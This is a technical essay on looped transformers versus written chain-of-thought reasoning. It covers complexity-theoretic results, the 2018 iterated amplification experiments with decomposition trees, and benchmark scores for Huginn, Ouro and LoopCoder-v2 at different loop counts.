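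In the fourth row, log n loops achieve much more than log n written tokens because so few different chains of tokens are possible. For example, ten tokens from a two-word vocabulary can form only 1,024 chains. A wide circuit can check all of these at once and keep the one in which every token follows correctly from the tokens before it. When the number of tokens grows like log n, the number of possible chains grows only polynomially, so the whole check fits into TC⁰. This method fails for loops because they pass on full lists of numbers, which have far too many possible values to try.

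### Loops in place of written steps

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) also proved, in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, that for any ordinary transformer that answers after T reasoning tokens, some looped transformer gives the same answer after T loops. The looped model needs a few more layers in its block, somewhat longer vectors, and T blank tokens after the question. Each loop updates only one blank token, in order, using a counter to track its position. Attention then copies the result to the next position, and the feedforward network turns it into the input that the ordinary model would have received after writing that token.

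This method wastes most of the computation because each loop changes only one position. It shows that loops are at least as powerful as written steps when the model always picks its most probable token. It needs one blank token for each word in the chain of thought, and these tokens replace the text as the model's memory.

Another theorem in the paper limits how many parameters looping can save. A single looped layer can imitate a deep model with R different layers, but it needs R times as many attention heads and a feed-forward network about R times as wide, because it has to contain all of those layers and switch between them. Looping therefore saves parameters only when many of the deep model's layers would do much the same thing.

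Models trained on synthetic tasks learned repetitive solutions of this kind. Saunshi and colleagues compared k layers looped L times with a model of kL separate layers, training each from scratch. One task was to add up to 32 three-digit numbers without writing intermediate results. A 12-layer model got every 32-number sum right, a single layer got none, and a single layer looped 12 times got 99.6%. The second task was to follow 32 successive jumps through a string of 256 letters. Six separate layers scored 99.6%, one layer scored 49.0%, and one layer looped six times scored 99.5%.

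The third task used artificial arithmetic problems in which each quantity depends on others, up to four levels deep. The single layer scored 24.5% without looping, 52.3% with two loops, 69.9% with four and 73.2% with eight, matching eight separate layers. These results come from small models on tasks built to have repetitive solutions. Addition lies in TC⁰, so a model of some fixed depth could in principle add lists of any length. The single layer's failure on addition therefore shows how little one layer can do in practice, but doesn't confirm the theoretical limit.

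A model can also divide the work between loops and text. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, start with a transformer that simulates a Turing machine by writing tokens, then do the computation for every L of those tokens in L loops. This reduces both the output and the earlier text the model has to keep by a factor of L. But the original simulation writes many tokens for each step of the Turing machine, and the proof allows L to grow only about as fast as this overhead. Even at the largest L, the number of written tokens still grows in proportion to the number of machine steps. The construction also assumes that the attention cache already holds the right data when the model starts, and doesn't count the work of putting it there.

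### Depth against size

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) represents a calculation as a graph in which each node is an operation and the arrows show which results it needs. A model that writes out its reasoning can work through the graph one node at a time, so the number of tokens it needs is proportional to the number of nodes. A looped model can compute a whole level of the graph in each loop, so the number of loops it needs is proportional to the graph's depth, which is the length of its longest path.

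Loops need fewer steps than written reasoning when many operations can run in parallel. For example, adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes roughly a thousand written steps but only ten loops. If each operation instead needs the result of the one before, the 1,023 operations form a single chain, and looping takes about as many steps as writing them out.

Xu and Sato also show that (log n)ᵏ loops reach TCᵏ, while the same number of written steps stays within TCᵏ⁻¹. But their looped model must be large enough to hold a whole level of the graph to compute it at once, so its parameter count grows with the size of the graph. They also allow a different model for every input length. In Merrill and Sabharwal's padding theorems, by contrast, the weights stay fixed and blank tokens provide the extra workspace.

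Xu and Sato trained small models on four tasks with shallow graphs. One was the word problem, which involves finding the combined effect of a sequence of 64 operations, much like tracking shuffled cups. Another was edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one string into another.

| Accuracy (%) | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problem | 0.8 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
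| Graph connectivity | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.4 | 100.0 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.6 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance | 72.9 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 94.8 |

On the word problem, accuracy rose from 0.8% with four loops to 100% with six (log₂ 64). Looping usually needed fewer steps than writing text, although 64 written steps beat eight loops on edit distance. A loop also takes more computation than a token here, because it recomputes the lists for the entire sequence. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting times are similar, because writing one token at a time leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

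The theory also assumes bidirectional attention, which most language models lack. In the looped model defined in *To CoT or To Loop?* (2025), every position can draw on every other, including later ones. Huginn and Ouro use causal attention, so the early words of a question can't draw on later ones, however many times the layers repeat. The padding paper by Merrill and Sabharwal works around this by spreading the model's work over blank copies of the input, one for each layer. Without these blanks, the model has less room to work in parallel than the theorems assume.

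### What text adds: memory and randomness

Written tokens stay in the context, so a model gains memory as it reasons, whereas extra loops only rewrite the same vectors. To study how much this matters, *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) counts the bits that survive from one step to the next. A loop that carries only s vectors, each with d numbers of p bits, keeps s × d × p bits. A loop that carries a vector for each of n input tokens keeps n × d × p bits. With a chain of thought, the total grows with every token.

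Zhang proves that an ordinary computer can simulate T runs of the first kind of loop using about s × d × p + log n + log T bits of memory. Running a million loops therefore adds only about 20 bits, which are needed to count them. If the carried state is small, such a model probably can't solve the hardest problems in P however long it runs, although a model with a long enough chain of thought can.

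Huginn, Ouro and Nanbeige4.2-3B keep a list for every token, so this limit doesn't apply to them, but their memory still depends on the length of the input. If a short question requires many intermediate results, a looped model can store them only at the question's own token positions, unless someone adds padding. A model that reasons in text gains another position with each token it writes.

Reasoning tokens also introduce randomness, because the software usually samples each one from the model's probabilities. Some quantities are hard to compute exactly but easy to estimate from random trials, such as the number of ways to satisfy at least one of several conditions. Xu and Sato prove that a model can make such estimates by sampling reasoning tokens, while a looped model that uses neither reasoning tokens nor randomness can't match it. In their experiments, the model with reasoning tokens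 also sampled the valid colourings of a graph more evenly, while the looped model kept returning to a smaller set.

This advantage is less secure than the others. The proof assumes that some of these estimates cannot be computed efficiently without randomness. Theorists who expect that deterministic methods can always replace random ones with modest extra computation would reject that assumption. A looped model could also receive random numbers in its input. Huginn already does, though its training discourages the output from depending on them.

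### Suitable weights and trained weights

Nearly all of these theorems state that suitable weights exist. They don't show that training will find them, or that a trained model will keep working with more loops than it had in training. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) makes this point about its own architecture, in which L loops can connect points up to 3ᴸ links apart, so seven loops can cover 2,187 links. The layers can represent this computation, but layers trained at a fixed number of loops may behave differently when they run for longer.

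*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) describes a task that has a fast parallel solution, but training did not find one that worked on longer inputs. The task was to compute running totals over a string of n bits, which a looped model can do in about log n loops by combining neighbours. Models trained on 32-bit strings, with a number of loops that grew only with the logarithm of the length, failed at every greater length.

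It's also hard to tell how much a loop achieves without looking inside the model. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) distinguishes the number of steps in a task from the number of loops, because a loop updates all positions at once and a model might complete several steps in one loop or spread one step over several. In Xu and Sato's experiments, some tasks needed a curriculum that began with easier examples, even though good solutions certainly existed.

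### Problems without a parallel shortcut

For some problems, every known method takes many sequential steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) calls a problem inherently serial if it lies outside NC, meaning that no circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth (at most a fixed power of log n, where n is the input size) can solve it. Its standard example is finding the output of an arbitrary circuit from its wiring diagram and input, which the obvious method does by evaluating the gates in order. This problem is P-complete, so a shallow parallel method for it would yield one for every problem in P.

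Even simple rules can produce computations that seem to need many sequential steps. Rule 110 starts with a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and computes each new row from the one before. Eight rules determine a cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. No known method finds the value of a cell many rows down without essentially working through the rows in between.

Liu and colleagues conjecture that physical simulation, long-term decision making and mathematical question answering are inherently serial too. If so, larger parallel models won't be enough for these tasks, which will need more sequential computation. They count repeated layers and chains of thought among the methods that can supply it. But repeating a network doesn't always add sequential computation. They also prove that diffusion models, which refine an output over many rounds, stay in TC⁰ if the network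 they repeat is in TC⁰, because the output quickly approaches its final form and later rounds add little. Similarly, if a looped model's state settles after a few loops, the remaining loops add no further sequential computation.

If NC is smaller than P, an inherently serial problem needs more loops than any fixed power of log n. This doesn't settle whether the number must grow in proportion to the length of the chain of steps. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) describes linear growth as plausible for a chain of functions applied one after another, but as an open conjecture. The best known methods do need steps in proportion to the length. A model that works out one row of Rule 110 per layer application would need 10,000 applications for 10,000 rows, while Ouro has 192.

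A model can shorten the chain somewhat by memorising the combined result of several steps. A cell's value ten rows down depends on 21 cells in the starting row, so a table with 2²¹ entries, about two million, would let the model jump ten rows at a time. Jumping 20 rows would take a table with 2⁴¹ entries, about two trillion. Each extra row makes the table four times larger, so memorisation can shorten a long chain only by a modest factor.

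The hypothesis concerns the hardest cases of each problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may work for most of the cases people meet, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. Their case for mathematical questions rests on evaluating arithmetic circuits, which is P-complete when the circuits can be arbitrarily deep, but a school exercise with four or five dependent steps fits easily into an ordinary model's layers. For decision problems, they suggest looking only a limited number of moves ahead, which caps the required depth but can miss later consequences.

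## Which decomposition trees could fit into one looped call?

A decomposition tree can fit into one call to a looped model only if its longest chain of dependent steps, after any shortcuts, is no longer than the model's effective depth. The number of questions matters less than which ones depend on the answers to others. The first experiments on iterated amplification used tasks small enough to count both the questions and the dependent steps exactly.

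### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues trained a small transformer on five algorithmic tasks. The model had to answer each question from a given set of facts, such as the complete table of a permutation (a rule that reorders a list). A short hand-written program, the "decomposition oracle", replaced the human overseer. It split every question by a fixed rule and could look up single facts directly.

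| Task | Typical question | Rule for splitting it | Calls to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powers | Where does x end up after k applications of the permutation? | Halve k and apply twice | 7,000 |
| Variable definitions | What is the value of x? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Wildcard sums | What is the total of a function over all strings matching 0??1?0? | Put 0, then 1, in the first gap and add the results | 10,000 |
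| Shortest path | How far is it from s to t? | Find the first stop on the way, then ask again from there | 24,000 |
| Finding a label | Which label belongs to the group of points containing x? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask again from there | 20,000 |

Each task's size, such as the number of elements in the permutation, rose from 8 to 64 during training, increasing whenever the model predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly. The network had six layers for reading the facts and three for working on the question, and each layer ran once.

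For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of model on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with "at worst a modest slowdown" and about twice the computation per question. It needed only the thousands of oracle calls in the table, while the comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers. Both methods had to start with small instances to learn in a reasonable time.

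The trained model has no recursive structure and doesn't have to copy the tree. Nine layers were enough for these tasks at these sizes, but Christiano and colleagues don't report which methods the model learned, so their results don't show that the layers worked through the trees. A program did all the splitting, so the results also don't show whether people can split real questions usefully.

Christiano and colleagues didn't count how many steps in their trees had to happen in sequence. The step counts below are new, calculated from their splitting rules and from published results about transformers.

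### Sixty-three lookups in six rounds

If σ is a permutation of 64 elements, σᵏ(x) is the element reached from x after applying σ k times. The oracle splits such questions with two rules:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To find σ⁶³(x), it applies σ³¹ twice and then looks up one more step. The 31st powers split in the same way into 15th powers, then 7th, then 3rd. The tree has five levels, with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 questions. Each of the 16 questions at the bottom takes three lookups and each of the 15 above takes one, for a total of 63.

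Although the tree is only five levels deep, all 63 lookups have to happen one after another. The second subquestion is where 31 more steps lead from the answer to the first, so the oracle can't pose it until the first is answered. The same is true at every level. A model that copied the tree would take as many sequential steps as one that walked from x.

Squaring the whole permutation is much faster. If σ sends 5 to 12 and 12 to 40, then σ² sends 5 to 40. A transformer can look this up for all 64 elements at once, so one round turns the table for σ into the table for σ². In each round below, the model applies its current table to the answer so far while it squares the table for the next round.

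| Round | Answer so far | Table for the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ(x) | σ² |
| 2 | σ³(x) | σ⁴ |
| 3 | σ⁷(x) | σ⁸ |
| 4 | σ¹⁵(x) | σ¹⁶ |
| 5 | σ³¹(x) | σ³² |
| 6 | σ⁶³(x) | none needed |

This takes 326 lookups, about five times as many as walking, but only six rounds. For a smaller exponent, the model leaves the answer unchanged in some rounds.

The 2018 network had room for a similar method. Suppose each element's position stores a list of the next elements on its path. A layer can double the list's length by attending to the last element on it and appending that element's own list. Six layers would give every element a list of its next 64 steps before the question arrived, so a question layer would only have to read entry k. At six bits per entry, the list takes 384 bits, and each position held 512 numbers. Whether the trained network did anything like this is unknown.

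The shortcut works because the first subquestion has only 64 possible answers, so the model can prepare the second subquestion for each of them before the first is answered. It could do the same after a yes-or-no question. But if the first reply is a ten-token sentence in Gemma3-1B's vocabulary, there are 2¹⁸⁰ possible replies, far too many to prepare for. The model would have to narrow the replies to a few plausible ones, or find a compact summary of the reply that the next question depends on.

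### Chains of definitions

In the variable task, each definition either sets a variable to a number from 1 to 8, as in x := 3, or applies a function f to two earlier variables, as in x := f(y, z). The facts include a table of f. To evaluate x, the oracle asks for y and z in separate questions that can run at the same time. However, y may depend on another variable, which depends on another, so the depth of the tree can be nearly equal to the number of definitions.

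These definitions can describe any logic circuit, because every circuit can be built from NAND gates and f can be a NAND gate. If 1 means false and 2 means true, f(y, z) only needs to be false when y and z are both true, and true otherwise. A general shortcut for the variable task would therefore also be a shortcut for evaluating circuits. Circuit evaluation is P-complete, so most theorists expect that no such shortcut exists.

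Without a shortcut, a looped model can still evaluate all the variables on one level together. Merrill and Sabharwal describe how a repeated block of two layers can do this for circuits. Every gate starts as "undefined", and in each loop, the gates whose inputs are known compute their values. Each loop evaluates one more level, so a circuit of depth ℓ takes ℓ loops. The gates may be listed in any order, provided some attention heads can look at later tokens. The variable task probably needs a third layer in the block to look up f.

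This method also avoids repeated work. Suppose the first two of 64 variables are constants and each later variable depends on the two before it. The oracle's tree for the last variable has about 21 trillion questions because the oracle evaluates the same variables repeatedly, but only 64 of the questions are distinct. A looped model stores each value once, at the token for that variable, and finishes after 62 loops.

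This chain has a shortcut because only two values carry forward at any point. Two numbers from 1 to 8 have 64 possible combinations, so each step can be written as a table with 64 entries, and the model can combine tables in pairs as it did with permutations. If eight values carried forward, each table would need 8⁸ entries, or nearly 17 million. Cases are hard when many intermediate results stay in use for a long time.

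The 2018 experiments contained few long chains. At full size, the first eight variables were constants, and each later one was defined using two randomly chosen earlier variables. Fewer than 4% of questions about such a list involve a chain of ten or more definitions, so the good results on this task are weak evidence about deep trees.

A model trained on shallow examples can learn to remove one level of the tree per loop. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a looped transformer with only 280 trainable parameters that evaluates logic expressions such as ((1 or 0) and (not 0)). In each loop, it evaluates all the most deeply nested brackets at once and replaces each with its value. After training only on expressions one or two levels deep, it made no errors on deeper ones. Much of this success came from the design, which gave the model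 a built-in way to count brackets and confined attention to one bracketed part at a time. Questions in ordinary language have no brackets to show how deeply they are nested.

### Counting steps in any tree

Suppose a tree has d levels and every question above the bottom level has b subquestions. Each question also takes s steps of its own, which cover choosing the subquestions and combining the replies. The number of questions is

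n = 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ⁻¹

and the total work is s × n. The number of sequential steps, T, depends on how many subquestions have to wait for one another. If the longest waiting chain under each question contains c of its b subquestions, then

T = s × (1 + c + c² + … + cᵈ⁻¹).

When all the subquestions are independent, c is 1 and T is s × d. When each one depends on the previous one, c equals b and T equals the total work. The permutation tree has b = 2 and c = 2, so T equals the total work even though the tree is shallow. The tree for wildcard sums also has b = 2, but its subquestions are independent, so c = 1. With six gaps it has 127 questions on seven levels, and a transformer can skip most of these levels because attention can average over all the matching strings at once.

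The next table applies the formula to the earlier tree of 29,524 questions, which has ten levels and three subquestions per question. It assumes four layer applications per question, which is optimistic for anything a person would have to think about. The last column shows how many times Ouro's 48-layer stack would have to run.

| How the three subquestions depend on each other | Sequential steps | Loops of 48 layers |
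|---|---|---|
| All independent | 40 | 1 |
| One waits for another | 4,092 | 86 |
| Each waits for the one before | 118,096 | 2,461 |

On the same assumptions, Ouro's usual four loops (192 layer applications) are enough for 48 levels if the subquestions are independent, five if one depends on another, and four if each depends on the one before. Eight loops would be enough for 96, six, and still only four levels, respectively.

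T is an upper estimate if the model can find shortcuts like the squaring method. The formula also counts repeated questions separately, as in the tree of 21 trillion. If many branches contain the same question, the total work shrinks to the number of different questions, but the longest chain stays the same.

### Work, memory and knowledge

A tree with short chains can still be too large for one call. If each of the tree's 29,524 questions takes one pass through a model's layers, a student (the distilled model) that runs those layers four times does about 1/7,400 of the tree's computation. The student can match the tree only if most of that computation was repeated or unnecessary, or if each question used only a small part of the model.

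Memory is just as limiting. The bottom level of the same tree has 19,683 questions, and a student that copied the tree in parallel would have to work on all of them at once. With a 200-token prompt, Huginn's state holds about 1.06 million numbers, or 54 for each bottom-level question, whereas an ordinary call has 5,280 for each token. More loops don't add memory. Blank tokens do, but they also increase the computation in every loop.

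The known shortcuts also often need a lot of space. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a single layer looped about log₂ n times can combine n reorderings of a set of objects. Their feed-forward network has an entry for every pair of reorderings, which comes to 14,442 units for five objects. Sixty-four objects have about 10⁸⁹ reorderings, so this version is impossible at that size. Spreading each reordering over 64 tokens, as in the squaring method, makes the problem manageable but makes the input 64 times as long.

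Looping also doesn't give the model new facts. In the 2018 experiments, the model received every fact it needed along with the question. In a realistic tree, overseers might look up documents or ask about the cost of particular rail lines, while the trained model has only its prompt and its weights. If neither contains a figure, more loops can't recover it unless the model can work it out from information it has. The model also has to learn the overseer's value judgments from the training answers, such as whether to accept a certain risk for a cheaper railway.

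### Shortcuts, gradual training and repeated calls

Defenders of distillation can reply that training may find shortcuts, and there is some evidence for this. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, trained ordinary transformers to make repeated jumps through a string of letters. Each jump goes back to the previous occurrence of the current letter, then moves to the letter after it. Four-layer models learned to make up to four jumps, five-layer models up to eight, and six-layer models up to 16, the most tested. The models' attention patterns closely matched the doubling method. Sanford and colleagues also prove that a single layer with written reasoning needs at least one token per jump, unless the layer is very large.

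Looped models with enough loops seem to follow a path one hop at a time, even when a shorter route exists. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained small looped models to take up to 15 hops around a ring of 16 nodes, given the links in shuffled order. They then trained simple classifiers to detect which nodes the model had reached after each layer. A two-layer block run 16 times usually moved about one hop per loop. On a 12-hop question, it still made every forward hop, although four hops backwards would have reached the same node. An eight-layer block run four times had fewer loops than hops, so it fitted several hops into each loop.

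A shortage of steps may therefore push a model towards a faster method, but a developer can't count on training to find one just because it exists. None of the models with eight or fewer layer applications learned the ring task in the main set of runs, although doubling would cover 15 hops in four rounds. In three training runs on a ring of 32 nodes, a four-layer block looped eight times mastered six hops in one run and at most one hop in the other two. Sesodia and colleagues used models with at most 26 million parameters, so larger ones may do better.

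Another reply is that amplification adds only one level per round, so the student never has to learn the whole tree at once. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) gives this idea theoretical support. In its task, a model applies k permutations from the prompt, alternating with k hidden ones that it has to learn. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can do this, which means seven layers for k = 64.

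Those seven layers may be hard to learn from the hardest examples alone. Wang and colleagues prove that if every example has k steps, a broad class of learning methods needs data or computation that grows exponentially with k. They treat this class as a good model of gradient descent. If the training data also include examples with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps, the data and computation needed grow only polynomially. The easier examples may come first or be mixed in with the rest. Iterated amplification produces this kind of mixture, and Christiano and colleagues chose their training questions so that every subquestion would come up reasonably often.

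Gradual training makes the answers easier to learn, but it doesn't lengthen the forward pass. After each round the student has to fit one more level into the same layers, and eventually another level won't fit. Developers could add loops as training goes on. If the subquestions are independent, each new level needs only s more layer applications. If one depends on another's answer, each new level needs roughly twice as many loops as the last.

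Errors can also build up from round to round. Suppose the student answers 99% of the 3rd-power questions correctly, and each higher level needs two correct answers from the level below. If nothing corrects the mistakes, accuracy on the 63rd power falls to 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this. At each level, their amplified system was slightly less accurate than the student was one level down.

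Finally, developers could keep the top of the tree as separate calls and call the student once for each branch below. In the ten-level example, if a student can absorb seven levels, 40 calls (13 at the top and 27 below) replace the original 29,524. The questions and answers passed between these calls would still be text.

Some systems already work this way. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model examines a long input, splits the task and passes the parts to further model calls. The first split strongly affects the final result, although the model often recovers from a bad one. A small model, Qwen3-8B, scored higher after it was trained on records of a much larger model splitting tasks this way. Unlike the student in iterated amplification, the small model learns to split tasks as well as answer them.

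*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that nesting such calls to a fixed depth gives no advantage in principle over reasoning in a single text, while unlimited depth gives exponentially greater computing power. The paper also warns that mistakes in subtasks can spread to the final answer as the depth grows.

Loops and calls can substitute for each other, but the exchange saves little time in a fully sequential tree. With four loops per call, Ouro could absorb the bottom four levels of the ten-level example, leaving 1,093 calls. Absorbing a fifth level would take 11 loops per call and leave 364 calls, so the total number of loops would fall only from 4,372 to 4,004. Most of the saving would come from writing and reading fewer questions and answers.

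## Do trained models get better with more loops?

Trained looped models get better with more loops, but usually only up to about the number they ran in training. Performance keeps improving for longer on tasks that take several steps of reasoning than on tasks that test recall. Huginn is a good example because it was trained with random loop counts, so the same model can run with one loop or with 32.

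### Huginn from one loop to 32

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific writing. The table gives its accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing scores 25%.

| Test | 1 loop | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 47.1 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
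| HellaSwag (most plausible next sentence) | 29.3 | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 24.1 | 28.0 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 23.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |

Accuracy on SciQ has almost stopped improving after eight loops, while accuracy on MMLU is still barely above guessing. Mathematics and programming scores improve for longer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huginn solved nothing with one loop and 35% or 42% with 32 loops, depending on how strictly the answer format was marked. Raschka says HellaSwag mostly levels off after about eight loops, while GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval benefit from more. The levelling off is gradual, since HellaSwag still gained six points between 8 and 16 loops.

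Comparing against the one-loop scores exaggerates the benefit, since Huginn rarely ran so few loops in training. A fairer comparison is with an unlooped model of the same size, which Geiping and colleagues trained on the same data for 180 billion tokens. It solved about 2% of the GSM8K problems, while Huginn at the same stage solved 9% to 10%. The relative gap was smaller on SciQ, where the unlooped model scored 73% and Huginn scored 81%. But Huginn also did far more computation per token than the unlooped model.

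Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. Their results include a model of that size, an early version of OLMo 2 that, like Huginn, was trained on 800 billion tokens. Huginn scored higher on HumanEval (23.2% against 17.7%) and on harder mathematics problems (12.6% against 5.7%), about the same on GSM8K, and much lower on MMLU (31.4% against 59.5%). The comparison is rough because the two models were trained on different data, but it suggests that looping makes up for missing parameters much better in mathematics than in general knowledge.

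### Ouro against larger models

Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn had. They ran versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters with four loops each and compared the results with larger ordinary models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning puzzles) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
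| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that looping makes each parameter as useful as two or three in an unlooped model. Much of that advantage could come from the training data. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but Ouro's last stage of training concentrated on mathematics and code and included many questions with worked answers. This may explain much of Ouro's large lead on MATH500. None of the larger models is an unlooped version of Ouro trained on the same data, so the table can't separate the effect of the loops from that of the data.

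Ouro is also efficient only in its number of parameters. According to *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026), the 2.6-billion-parameter version uses 2.63 times as much computation per token as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, and 6.75 times as much as the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. After further training by reinforcement learning, Ouro solved eight of the 30 problems (26.7%) on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved one (3.33%). The exam is short and the two models had different kinds of reinforcement learning, which limits the comparison.

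The next table shows the larger Ouro model's scores at different numbers of loops. The MMLU scores are for the base model. The other two rows give scores on olympiad problems and the 2024 AIME for the "Thinking" version, which writes out its reasoning.

| Loops | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.6 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 39.3 |
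| AIME 2024 | 3.0 | 52.0 | 70.3 | 64.7 | 57.0 | 56.3 | 49.7 | 39.0 |

The second loop brings most of the gain and the fourth adds little. Scores fall beyond four loops, the most Ouro ran in the later stages of training. The drop is gentle on MMLU and steep on the tests with written reasoning, probably because each slightly worse token becomes part of the input for all later ones. The smaller Thinking model declined less. Its olympiad score peaked at 72.3 with five loops and was still 66.8 with eight. On a set of 330 harmful requests, however, both sizes of Ouro kept giving fewer harmful responses as the loop count rose to eight, the most that Zhu and colleagues tested.

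### Stored facts and reasoning

To find out where the gain comes from, Zhu and colleagues tested memory and reasoning separately in small models. To test memory, they generated biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 invented people, each with a birth date, a university, an employer and two other attributes. Because the attributes were random, the researchers could calculate how many bits a model had to store to reproduce them. Models with 1 to 40 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, whether they ran once or looped four times.

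The reasoning test used nested arithmetic, such as (a × b) + c, with each result replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The model had to answer without writing any steps. On expressions with up to 24 operations, a three-layer model scored 11.0% with one pass and 92.2% with four loops. A model with twelve separate layers, which does as much computation as the looped model, scored 34.8%. Six layers looped twice scored about the same, 35.1%, so the advantage also depended on the number of layers and how many times they were looped.

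In a third experiment, the models learned facts about invented people and then answered questions that combined three of them, such as who taught the instructor of a given person's teacher. Looped models needed fewer example questions to learn this than unlooped models with the same number of parameters. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because a looped model needs to learn a procedure only once, while a deep unlooped model has to learn it again in different layers.

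According to Raschka, *Beyond Parameters* (2025) also found that reusing layers left the amount of memorised information nearly unchanged but improved performance on multi-step mathematics problems. Loops could therefore help a distilled model combine the facts that an overseer's helpers would have looked up, but storing those facts still takes parameters.

### More steps than the training examples had

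*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how models combine stored facts in a single forward pass. To work out who is married to the performer of "Imagine", an ordinary transformer finds the performer, John Lennon, in its early layers and his wife, Yoko Ono, in later ones. But if training has stored the fact about Lennon's marriage only in the early layers, the later layers can't use it. A looped model runs the early layers again, so every stored fact is available at every step.

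In the first experiment, the researchers trained small models on 40,000 facts about invented entities and on questions that combined two facts. They left 5% of the facts out of all the combined questions, then tested the models on questions that combined those facts. A four-layer model run once and a model with eight separate layers both failed completely. Four layers looped twice learned to answer the questions after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and four loops cut this to about 2,000. The ability appeared long after the models had memorised their training questions.

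The second experiment tested longer chains. Training started with two-fact questions and moved on to the next length whenever the model answered 95% of held-out questions correctly. Reaching four facts took more than 1.3 million training steps, but after that a model trained on varying loop counts needed very few more steps to reach 19 facts, apparently because it had already found the rule.

To compare loop counts fairly, the researchers then trained several models on chains of at most 12 facts. With the same number of loops as in training, none of the models handled longer chains well. With extra loops, the model trained with six loops handled chains of up to 14 facts, and the one trained with eight handled up to 19. Models trained with four loops or fewer did not improve with extra loops.

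Even the model trained on varying loop counts stopped improving after about 15 loops. In every model, the correct answer's lead over the strongest alternative grew for some loops and then shrank, and its peak was smaller for longer chains. Kohli and colleagues call this "overthinking" and found that supplying the question again in every loop, as Huginn does, didn't prevent it. They also found that Huginn's stopping rule often ended the looping too early, when the prediction had stopped changing but was still uncertain. Stopping only when the prediction was also confident gave better results.

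*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* also found that a small looped model could handle longer routes through a graph than those in its training data, which fixed-depth models could barely do. On two other tasks, one with nested logic and one with relations described in text, the looped model came within two points of ordinary models with 4 to 6.4 times as many parameters. All of these models learned artificial tasks that repeat one operation many times, and such tasks suit a looped design far better than most questions do.

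### Why the third loop can hurt

*LoopCoder-v2* shows the gains ending much earlier in a larger model. It compares four 7-billion-parameter models trained on 18 trillion tokens of text and code, with one, two, three or four loops. Each model was tested with the number of loops it was trained with.

| Test | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 43.0 | 64.4 | 27.6 | 22.4 |
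| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 27.4 | 35.4 | 28.6 | 24.5 |
| Average of ten tests | 38.0 | 46.5 | 36.9 | 34.3 |

A second loop helped a great deal and a third undid the gain. However, these models loop in an unusual way. To save time, they run the second loop for one token alongside the first loop for the next. This works only because each later loop receives the previous token's state instead of its own token's state. By the paper's estimate, this mismatch does about the same harm at every loop, while the benefit shrinks quickly after the second. An ordinary looped model has no such mismatch, so the collapse at three loops may not carry over to Ouro or Huginn. The shrinking benefit probably does, since Ouro's scores show it too.

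Looping and written reasoning also worked well together. Training the two-loop model to write out its reasoning raised its LiveCodeBench score from 35.4 to 62.3. The authors report that written reasoning did not help the unlooped model on such tasks.

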